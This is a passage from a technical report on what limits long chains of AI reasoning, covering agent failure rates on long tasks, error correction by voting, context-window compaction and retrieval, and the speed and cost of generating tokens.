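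success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

for a task of length *t*. This is the formula for radioactive decay. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time.

Ord's model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. By eye, his curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable parameter instead of two, but he ran no formal comparison.

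People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but his squaring rule gives 0.4%, so the gap is wider than he describes. People may be better than models at recovering from mistakes.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard. Another analyst had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve,

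success rate = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ)

where *s* sets the time scale. A *k* of 1 gives a constant hazard, and a smaller *k* means the hazard falls as the task goes on. Every AI model came out below 1, most of them near 0.6, and people at about 0.37.

The difference matters for very long and very short tasks. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have a 6% chance of completing a 40-hour task if its hazard were constant, and a 20% chance if *k* were 0.6. It would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about nine minutes with a constant hazard, but only up to about half a minute with a *k* of 0.6. METR's own type of curve fits about as well as the flexible one but gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer, so Ord considers such figures deeply uncertain.

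A falling hazard could also be an illusion, as Ord warned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The agent then succeeds on 47% of 100-minute tasks and 44% of 200-minute ones. The hazard within each task is constant, but it appears to nearly vanish after the first 100 minutes because almost all the successes at longer lengths come from the easy tasks.

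Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't distinguish these explanations, but repeated runs of the same task can help. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind is to succeed. If the hazard is concentrated early in a task, the two short runs are less likely to both succeed, because each has to get through the high-risk start. If the hazard rises over time, they are more likely to both succeed.

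In METR's data, the most capable agents were typically about as likely to succeed twice at one task as to succeed once at a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Under a constant hazard, the second task would be twice as long, so this suggests a rising hazard. No model's results clearly showed a falling hazard. For all five leading models in the older of two data releases, even runs started at different times pointed to a rise. In the newer release, the finding disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people directly.

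The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued. METR's tasks are all separate, so its data can't test this. Long tasks might be harder for AI in ways that human working time doesn't capture. Running agents on versions of the same task cut to different lengths would help settle this.

### Repairing mistakes

The formula *q*ⁿ no longer holds once a model can notice and fix its mistakes. Suppose 0.1% of steps go wrong and the model catches and fixes nine mistakes in ten. The effective error rate falls to 0.01%, which raises the chance of finishing 1,000 steps correctly from 37% to 90%. Fixing mistakes uses extra tokens, but the chance of success no longer has to fall sharply as the reasoning gets longer.

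Checking can also introduce errors. If the same model wrongly changes one correct step in 1,000, it adds more errors than it leaves unfixed, and its chance of success drops to 33%. Wrong changes like these may have lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles, where models reconsidered earlier deductions in their long answers.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that corrects errors by voting instead of review. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models could usually write out the whole solution for five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves, but almost never for many more.

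MAKER uses a separate call to the model for every move. Each call receives a written strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system draws answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the next call. If an answer is right with probability *q* and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, the right move wins with probability

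*q*ᵏ / (*q*ᵏ + (1 − *q*)ᵏ)

With a 0.1% error rate per move, taking one vote per move gives practically no chance of completing a million moves without a mistake. Voting until one answer leads by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. In theory, weaker models could also succeed with larger leads. A lead of four gives a 99% chance at a 1% error rate, and a lead of eight gives 98% at a 10% error rate. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. The votes on each move can run in parallel, but the moves themselves must run one after another, so extra chips would remove errors without shortening the sequence.

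The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. It made every move correctly. They also threw out any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Past about 700 tokens, the error rate jumped from around 0.1% to about 10%, apparently because a model that wrote that much about one move had become confused. Without these rules, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independent errors would produce. Even with them, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

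Giving each call more moves would undermine the scheme, because all of them have to be right for the vote to count. The paper's cost formula implies that, with a 1% error rate, 100 moves per call would roughly double the cost and 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The work is already divided into steps, and the prompt explains how to choose each one. The position of the disks gives each call all the information it needs. Each step has only one right move, so matching votes are easy to count, and the model chooses that move far more often than any particular wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, but they set out to test how well a model carries out a solution rather than whether it can find one.

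A research problem may have none of these features. Several next steps may be reasonable, so correct votes would split, and a valid step may lead nowhere, which may become clear only much later. If the model's most common idea is wrong, voting selects it. MAKER therefore shows that errors need not limit the length of a task whose method is known and whose steps can be judged separately, but it doesn't show how to find the method.

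### Getting stuck

A model that searches for a method by revising its own answers can fail in a different way. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* argues that the model often stops exploring after a few rounds and settles into what the paper calls an attractor, a set of answers it is unlikely to leave. The model tends to reuse the reasoning in its previous attempt, so each new round produces much the same answer.

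The study tested three ways of building on earlier answers. Reasoning cache summarises the last answer and tries again from the summary. Self-refine criticises the last answer and revises it. Recursive self-aggregation keeps 12 answers at a time and writes each new one after reading a random selection of them. The study ran all three with three open models on olympiad mathematics, another set of hard mathematics problems and reasoning games. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within four rounds, and 74.7% ended in one.

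Settling is harmless if the answer is right. To find harmful cases, the study compared pairs of settled runs on the same question. In 15.4% of pairs, one run had settled on only wrong answers and the other had not. Since only one of the two runs in each such pair was trapped, at least 7.7% of settled runs were trapped on problems the model could have solved. Escaping these traps would raise accuracy by at least about 5.8 percentage points.

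The remedy was to pick a model at random for every call, because different models might get stuck in different places. The table shows results for GPT-OSS 120B, the strongest of the three models, and for a mixture of all three, averaged over the three problem sets.

| Method | Stuck within four rounds, GPT-OSS 120B alone | Stuck within four rounds, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning cache | 38% | 18% |
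| Self-refine | 41% | 21% |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 81% | 56% |

GPT-OSS 120B did not consistently beat independent attempts by revising its own work. A search that mixed models found a right answer at some point on 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than the same number of independent attempts. Exploration was best when the weaker models took about one call in six. Mixing models of the same family or of similar ability helped least.

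But mixing models also made the system more likely to abandon a right answer after finding it, and a plain mixture ended up less accurate than GPT-OSS 120B alone. Accuracy improved only with a schedule that balanced the mixture's wider exploration against the strong model's better record of keeping right answers. The gain was 2.2 points on the olympiad problems (about nine questions out of 400) and 2.3 points on the games (about two out of 100).

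The gains are small, and the study tested no frontier models. The methods it tested also received no outside information, so they had no external evidence that an answer was wrong. An agent that runs its code or checks a proof formally gets such evidence on every attempt, which may help it abandon a wrong answer. But it also has to carry forward a much longer record, which eventually fills the context window.

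## Can reasoning continue once the context window is full?

A branch that writes 50 tokens a second fills a million-token window in less than six hours, and sooner if it also reads files or web pages. To continue, the system has to remove some of the tokens. How much the extra reasoning helps then depends on what the system keeps and how easily the model can retrieve what was removed.

### Why the window is finite

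Attention looks back over all the earlier tokens, so each new token takes more compute than the last. It also takes up memory, because each layer of the model stores a key and a value for every token so far. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value is the information it passes on. If a model stores 100 kilobytes per token, a million tokens take 100 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. According to *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), after a hundred thousand tokens the keys and values take up more of the chip's memory than the model's weights.

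In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on rented chips to measure how context window size affects cost. With a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000, each generated token cost 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

The largest current windows hold about a million tokens, somewhat more than the length of *War and Peace*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's flagship model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. OpenAI charges twice the usual input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.2 also hold about a million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.6 and many others have windows of 200,000 to 262,000.

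### The usable window is shorter

Leading models can reliably find one sentence in a million tokens of unrelated text. They do much worse when the answer depends on most of the text. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) showed this with GPT-5, which had a window of 272,000 tokens. On OOLONG, a test that requires classifying nearly every entry in a long list and combining the results, GPT-5 scored 44 out of 100 with inputs of 131,000 tokens. On a variant that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries, it scored 0.1 with inputs of 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window.

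Models lose less accuracy on ordinary questions about documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found that the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy at the longer length. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points and invented answers more often, while one model lost no accuracy.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) tested four open models as web-search agents on hard research questions and found that they often gave up, or gave a wrong answer they had expressed doubts about, long before the context window was full. GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its BrowseComp searches in one of these ways, and telling it to continue lowered the figure only to 57.8%. These failures became more common as unsuccessful attempts accumulated in the context, which suggests that removing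 old text can help even when there is room for it. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent systems now summarise well before the window fills for this reason.

### Dropping the oldest text

The simplest way to continue is truncation, which deletes the oldest text as new text arrives. It keeps recent text word for word and needs no extra model calls, but the model can no longer use anything that was deleted.

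Truncation does less harm if the agent can look things up again. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone-style apps that the agent can query repeatedly. With limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, truncation did as well as summarising or slightly better. Summarising did better only under the tightest limit, below 4,000 tokens, where it scored 72.8% against 42.2%. Both did worse than an agent that kept its full history. In a long derivation, by contrast, the early steps exist only in the model's own text, so truncation can permanently remove them.

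### Compaction

Compaction replaces the history with a shorter summary. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes the usual procedure. When the space left falls below a threshold, the system instructs the model to write down what it needs to continue. It then starts a new context with that summary and a short stretch of the most recent text, unchanged.

The summary tends to keep the general picture and lose the details. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) lists specific numbers, edge cases and exceptions to general rules among the first details lost. In mathematics, a summary might record a lemma but omit that it fails for *n* = 2.

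Compaction can also make an agent lose track of its progress. Min and colleagues restored agents to the same point in a task, once with the raw recent history and once with a summary of it, and let both continue for up to five actions. The agents working from summaries attempted more actions that the app rejected and repeated more of their earlier actions. Compaction also caused agents to fail some runs of certain tasks they had solved reliably.

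Badly timed or failed summaries do more damage. In an example from *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), a summary triggered at a fixed interval interrupted a line of reasoning and erased four facts the agent had already verified, leaving it to guess. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of full-summary attempts failed because of a mismatched length setting. The agents kept only a short fragment of their history and repeated finished work, and average turns rose from 22 to 30.

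Compaction can cost more than it saves if done constantly. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested a system that rewrote its memory at every step. The system produced 2.3 to 3.5 times as many output tokens and raised the bill by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, though most models still kept 92% to 100% of the values they had computed. Belcak and colleagues summarised less often and estimated savings of 2.2 to 8.8 times, but they assumed that customers pay less when they use shorter windows.

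Limiting the context to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens also caused little loss of accuracy. Across six kinds of multi-step task, the limits changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, by between −3.7 and +5.6 points. However, most of these tasks were not very long. On the software issues in SWE-bench Verified, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs never exceeded 18,000 tokens even with the full history, so the looser limits rarely took effect.

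In a harsher test, the context was summarised after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the software issues fell only from 84.4% to 82.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 70%. This is better evidence, but the agent can still reread the code it has written, because that code stays on disk. Abstract reasoning leaves no such record unless the system creates one.

### The ARC-AGI-3 result

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and remember them. The fewer actions a player needs compared with people, the higher its score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under the official setup.

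That setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still read its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, the score rose to 38.3%. The model also used about a sixth as many output tokens, partly because it spent less time thinking before each move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

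These figures come from OpenAI's own run and reflect both changes, so they don't show how much compaction contributed alone. MINT Research reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, called the result real and useful but excluded provider-specific settings from its verified scores.

ARC Prize later ran its own comparison with a newer model, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting when it carried forward only notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% with retained reasoning and compaction. The second setup used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both solved. The same model's score can therefore depend heavily on what is kept from one step to the next. But the games have fixed rules that a player can write down compactly once it has found them, and an open research problem may be harder to condense.

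### Ten summaries, or a hundred

Repeated summaries lose facts the same way the levels of a merging tree do. If each summary keeps a needed fact with probability *r*, the fact survives *n* summaries with probability *r*ⁿ. At *r* = 95%, only about 60% of such facts survive ten summaries.

| Summaries | *r* = 95% | *r* = 99% | *r* = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
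| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

The single chain of 100 million tokens from the start of this report would fill a million-token window about a hundred times.

Measured losses don't follow this curve. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on facts from long software conversations. The model answered 90.1% of questions correctly with the whole conversation in view, but only 43.2% after the conversation was summarized to a sixth of its length and new conversation was added. After two more rounds of summarizing and adding, it still answered 36.8%. Most of the loss came from the first summary, probably because the facts that survived it were the prominent ones, which later summaries also kept. The model was small and the compression severe, so a current frontier model would probably lose less.

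### Notes and retrieval

Summarising the context doesn't degrade notes saved in a file. Suppose an agent writes down 90% of the facts it will later need and finds a note 90% of the time when it needs it. It can then recover 81% of those facts, whether after ten summaries or a hundred. If each summary keeps *r* = 95% of the facts, notes preserve more than repeated summaries from the fifth summary on.

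*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tested whether a coding agent keeps facts after its context is compacted. The agent once read a file of ten invented facts, such as a deadline and an access code for a meeting, and the experimenters then deleted the file. In the first run, the agent had no notes, and 106 later summaries contained none of the facts. Two contained all ten, after the agent had accidentally come across them again, but the facts were gone after one more summary. In the second run, the system kept the facts in a separate store and put them back into the context after compaction. Many summaries still contained none of the facts, but the system put all ten back 139 times, so the agent didn't depend on the summaries.

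The experimenters chose those ten facts in advance, which avoids the hardest part, writing a summary or note before anyone knows what a later step will require. Colaco and Lahjouji therefore put more weight on whether a system can recover discarded material than on how well it chooses what to keep. A system can recover that material if it stores the full history and searches it. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches a long series of coin tosses. No summary of limited length can record every toss, but an agent with the full record can look up the 5,000th.

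Storage is cheap, so the main overhead of retrieval is the extra steps and the context space that the retrieved passages take up. Retrieval misses anything the agent doesn't search for. It also helps little with questions that depend on all the text at once, as the OOLONG scores below show.

### Handing parts to fresh copies

A recursive language model has other copies of itself read its input. The system stores the input in a programming environment and gives the main model only the input's length, its opening and a way to access it. The main model writes code that cuts the text into pieces and calls a fresh copy on each one. The copies' answers go into variables, and only a shortened printout enters the main model's context window. The code can loop, so the model can start thousands of calls without writing each one out.

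Zhang and colleagues compared this method with others using GPT-5. The table shows scores out of 100. Answering a BrowseComp-Plus question requires combining facts from several documents in a large collection.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 6 to 11 million tokens | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG in pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input at once | 0 (doesn't fit) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
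| Keyword retrieval | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Recursive, one level of copies | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The comparison is unfair to compaction because a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote its summaries to save money, while the recursive runs used the stronger GPT-5-mini for their copies. With one level of recursion, these runs cost $0.99 per question on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with $0.57 for compaction. A few recursive runs that went poorly cost far more than the rest.

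In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated the experiment with two open models and found that adding a second level lowered accuracy and could lengthen a task from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also saw accuracy fall on some tests with Qwen3-Coder, which often made programming errors that spread to the copies.

Delegating also isn't always better than summarising. In Xia and colleagues' web search tests, Qwen3.5 averaged 64.9% when it gave parts of the task to sub-agents, 59% to 61% with summaries and 54.4% with neither, but GLM-4.7 did better with summaries than with sub-agents. Both methods made the agents search much more, often more than twice as much on BrowseComp, so part of the gain came from continuing searches they would otherwise have abandoned.

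The most relevant test for long reasoning is LongCoT-mini, whose problems have interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them ordinarily and 50.6% as a recursive model, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints on how to divide the problems, it reached 65.6% overall and 32.0% in mathematics. Some of the gain may come from being able to run code, since the largest improvements were in chess and logic. The mathematics scores suggest that delegating to copies helps only when the main model can divide the problem well.

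### How much has to be in view at once

In theory, a finite window doesn't limit the number of reasoning steps. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a model of fixed size with a window of *s* tokens can solve the same yes-or-no problems as a computer whose memory is proportional to *s*. The window acts as working memory, and a computer with a small memory can run for a very long time. The construction is extremely slow because each step of the computation takes a number of tokens proportional to *s*. *Position* (2026) adds that a fixed model can handle inputs of any length only if something manages its context.

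The window is therefore no longer a hard limit for a problem whose state condenses well. The Towers of Hanoi run described earlier made over a million moves without a long window, because each call needed only the current position and the previous move. Most programming is similar because the files hold the state, and so is a proof that divides into lemmas with exact statements. Working from a condensed state loses some accuracy and takes extra tokens and time for rereading, and mistakes still build up however good the memory is.

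The context window matters more when a single step needs a lot of material at once. A program can compare every pair of entries in a long list by giving each pair to a separate model call. Finding a connection among hundreds of half-finished ideas is harder to divide, because choosing which ideas to look up requires a guess at the connection. If the relevant ideas don't fit in the window and no summary preserves what links them, a longer chain of reasoning won't help.

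## How fast can one line of reasoning run?

A line of reasoning whose working state can be condensed well can run for as long as someone is willing to wait, so its speed determines how far it gets. In 2026, leading models usually generate about 50 to 70 tokens per second for each request, and the fastest services reach 750 to 1,000. Most of the delay comes from moving data, and adding chips reduces that delay only up to a point.

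### Moving data takes longer than calculating

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and then do arithmetic with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, an analysis for Epoch AI, gives the figures needed to compare the two. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100 reads at most 3.3 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights would take 42 milliseconds. The arithmetic needs about two operations per weight, and the chip can do 10¹⁵ a second, so that part would take 0.14 milliseconds. (The example is idealised, since the weights wouldn't fit on one H100.)

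Providers use the idle time by batching, which means computing the next token for many requests in the same pass. Let *W* be the size of the weights in bytes, *N* their number, *B* the memory bandwidth, *C* the chip's operations per second and *b* the number of requests in the batch. Then

time per token = max(*W*/*B*, 2*Nb*/*C*)

Batching up to about 300 requests doesn't slow any of them down, and the cost per token falls as the batch grows. Past that point, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights from memory, so every request slows down. *Minions* (2025) puts the crossover above 100 requests for most models and hardware. The requests can also be branches of one problem. Running a single chain would leave nearly all of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused, while a few hundred branches would finish in the same time.

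### Why more chips stop helping

If *n* chips share the weights, each reads only 1/*n* of them. But the chips then have to combine their partial results, usually four times in each layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, which makes 320 exchanges per token, one after another. In Erdil's simple model, each exchange passes along a ring of about √*n* chips and back, at a microsecond per hop, so

time per token = 320 × 2 µs × (√*n* − 1) + 42 ms / *n*

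| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 ms | 19.6 ms | 51 |

The speed peaks at about 26 chips. An operator with 1,000 would connect them differently, so the real decline past that point would be gentler. But Erdil's more detailed model also includes two start-up delays for every exchange, totaling about 11 microseconds. Over 320 exchanges they add up to 3.5 milliseconds, so this language model would stay below 290 tokens a second on any number of H100s if it wrote one token per pass.

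Larger models generate tokens more slowly. Erdil's rule of thumb is that the time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. The best times measured on Google's PaLM models fit this closely, at 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion weights.

### The cost of the last doubling

A larger batch adds data to every exchange, so a provider who wants speed has to shrink the batch and spread the cost of the chips over fewer requests. The table uses Erdil's detailed model and assumes H100s rent for $2 an hour. The economical setting would suit customers who value speed highly. At the maximum speed, the chips serve one request at a time, and the last column is calculated from the number of chips this requires.

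| Model | Economical speed (tokens per second) | Cost per million tokens | Maximum speed | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 189 | about $70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 122 | about $220 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 215 | about $36 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | $4.53 | 106 | about $2,400 |

Going from the economical setting to the maximum at most doubles the speed but multiplies the cost by 33 to 530. The last column is the extreme end of the curve, and stopping slightly short of it would be far cheaper. The GPT-4 figures rely on outside analysts' account of its design.

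Long chains cost more per token because the chip also has to read the stored keys and values of all the earlier tokens, which requests can't share. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, these take up 360 kilobytes per token, or 36 gigabytes after 100,000 tokens. Reading that much for every new token costs at least $6 of chip time per million tokens written. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much per token, so design choices can reduce this cost, but it still grows with the length of the context.

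### Ways to go faster

Speculative decoding is the most common way to speed up generation without changing the model's answers. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in a single pass. The checks can run in parallel because the drafted tokens are already available. The system accepts drafted tokens up to the first rejection, replaces the rejected token, and starts a new draft. The acceptance rule gives every possible output exactly the same probability as if the large model had written it alone.

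If the large model accepts each token with probability *α* and the draft has *γ* tokens, a round produces (1 − *α*^*γ*)/(1 − *α*) tokens on average. Suppose a pass of the large model takes 10 milliseconds, a pass of the small one takes 1, and *α* is 80%. A round with seven drafted tokens takes 17 milliseconds and produces about four tokens, so each token takes 4.3 milliseconds instead of 10. Even if the small model took no time, the speedup could not exceed a factor of five, because long drafts nearly always contain a rejected token. Erdil found typical acceptance rates of 70% to 90% among Llama models. In his model, speculative decoding with 80% acceptance raises Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second, and Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95, at roughly the same cost.

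Faster memory speeds up inference less than proportionally. Groq's chips keep the weights in on-chip memory and read up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times as much as an H100, but Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the quickest provider using Nvidia chips. This roughly matches Erdil's simple model, in which the minimum time per token for large models is inversely proportional to the cube root of memory bandwidth, so 24 times the bandwidth would make generation about 2.9 times as fast. Reducing the delay per hop by the same factor would help more, and a tenfold cut would make generation about 4.6 times as fast. Cerebras builds each processor from an entire silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips, so much of the communication stays on one piece of silicon. That may explain why its gains have been larger than Groq's.

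Changing the model itself also works:

- Storing Llama 3 70B's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 raises its economical speed from 83 to 122 tokens a second in Erdil's model and cuts the cost by two-thirds. The coarser numbers can make the model less accurate.
- A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its weights for each token. If each token uses one-sixteenth of the experts, a lone request reads 6% of them. A batch of 100 reads nearly all of them, so the saving in reading time depends on keeping batches small.
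- Some designs, including PaLM's, run two parts of each layer side by side, which can halve the number of exchanges.

Diffusion language models refine a whole block of text at once, so they can need fewer passes than models that write one token at a time. One that finished 1,024 tokens in 32 passes would use 1/32 as many, though each pass takes more computation. Liu and colleagues' theorem suggests that diffusion models using fewer passes may fail on problems that need many dependent steps.

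### What speed costs in 2026

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service on Cerebras hardware that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second. This is up to 14 times as fast as standard processing, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Fast mode* documentation describes a cheaper option that is up to 2.5 times as fast as standard. It also now lists Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

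| GPT-5.6 Sol service | Tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 54 | $20 |
| Fast | up to about 134 | $40 |
| Ultrafast | up to 750 | none announced at launch |

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $25 per million output tokens for work that can wait, $50 for standard processing and $100 for Fast mode. Anthropic charged more for a similar gain in speed. According to dogwiz-blog's *Fast Mode* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's documentation from March, a Claude Opus model ran 2.5 times as fast for six times the standard price, or $150 per million output tokens.

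These speeds are mostly companies' claims about their best cases. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* notes that OpenAI didn't say what proportion of requests reach the maximum speed. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, a Cerebras post (Er, 2026), claims that Ultrafast is 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and five times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in its fast mode, using speeds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported for the Claude models. That would put Fable 5 at about 68 tokens a second and Opus 4.8 at about 150. Smaller models can be faster still. *Codex Spark* reports over 1,000 tokens a second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller variant that OpenAI optimised for speed.

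### How much one chain can write in a day

At 50 tokens a second, a chain of reasoning that never pauses generates 4.3 million tokens a day. At 750 it generates 65 million, and at 1,000, 86 million. The 100-million-token chain would take 23 days at 50 tokens a second and 37 hours at 750. At 750, it would also fill a million-token context window every 22 minutes, so the system would have to compact its history more than 60 times a day.

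A large parallel run writes far more than a single chain. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run averaged about 41 tokens a second each, or about 35 billion tokens a day in total. A single chain at 1,000 tokens a second would need 410 days to write that much. Speeding up a chain from 41 to 1,000 tokens a second makes it 24 times as long in the same time, whereas the number of branches can grow by a factor of thousands.

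One chain also costs little to run at these prices. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in Fast mode all day would produce about 11.6 million tokens and cost about $460, not counting input. Even if Ultrafast cost 100 times the standard price, a day's output would cost about $130,000. A laboratory with a billion dollars to spend on a problem could spend only a small fraction of it on the speed of one chain.

### Waiting for tools, people and experiments

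Generating tokens faster shortens only the time a model spends writing. Diario TI lists other delays, such as processing the input, calling tools and communicating with outside systems. Suppose a programming agent writes 3,000 tokens, which takes a minute at 50 tokens a second, and then waits a minute for the program to compile and the tests to run. At 750 tokens a second the writing takes four seconds, but the whole cycle only drops from 120 seconds to 64.

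Amdahl's law gives the general result if waiting time counts as the serial share. The table shows how much sooner an agent finishes.

| Share of time spent waiting | Tokens 2.5 times as fast | Tokens 14 times as fast | Instant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 12.4 | 100 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 8.5 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A model working on a proof without tools gets nearly the full benefit of faster generation. Most agents get less because of delays that hardly matter at 50 tokens a second but become important at 750. A round trip to a distant server can take 100 milliseconds. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 tool calls in a row loses ten seconds, enough time to write 500 tokens at the lower speed or 7,500 at the higher one. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* recommends that applications keep one connection open between tool calls to reduce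 this overhead.

Money can shorten some waits. A large test suite splits well across machines, and an experiment may run faster on more chips until it reaches its strong-scaling limit. An agent can also keep reasoning while a test runs, though it may have to discard that work if the test fails. Other delays are harder to shorten. A reviewer needs time to read a proposal, cells grow at their own rate, and a drug trial that follows patients for a year takes at least a year.

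OpenAI reports that its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and that Ultrafast is shortening this cycle so that several rounds fit in a working day. That is plausible if the model's work takes up most of the night. If the experiments are eight-hour training runs, generating tokens faster won't make several rounds fit in a working day. OpenAI doesn't say how long its experiments take.

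### How much faster could it get?

The best independent evidence is Erdil's comparison of three generations of Nvidia chips. Each generation raised speed at a given cost per token by around 25%. The maximum speed for Llama 3 70B rose from 105 to 132 to 152 tokens a second. By the square-root rule, a model with 56% more weights would cancel one generation's gain. The comparison stops at the H100, so newer chips may have done better.

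Ultrafast is a much bigger step, but it came mostly from moving the model to a different kind of hardware, a change that can't be repeated every year. OpenAI and Cerebras plan to add 750 megawatts of low-latency computing in stages up to 2028. That will let more customers use the fast service but won't necessarily make it faster.

As a rough extrapolation, two more hardware generations, each 25% faster, and a doubling from better drafting or sparser models would raise speed from 750 tokens a second to about 2,300. This assumes that frontier models don't grow and that wafer-scale hardware improves at the rate Nvidia's chips did, and neither is certain. This evidence doesn't suggest that a frontier model will reach 10,000 tokens a second within a few years, though a fast diffusion model that could reason well would change that. At 2,300 tokens a second, a chain could write about 200 million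 tokens a day if it never had to wait for anything.

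## Do larger teams of AI agents solve harder problems, or the same problems sooner?

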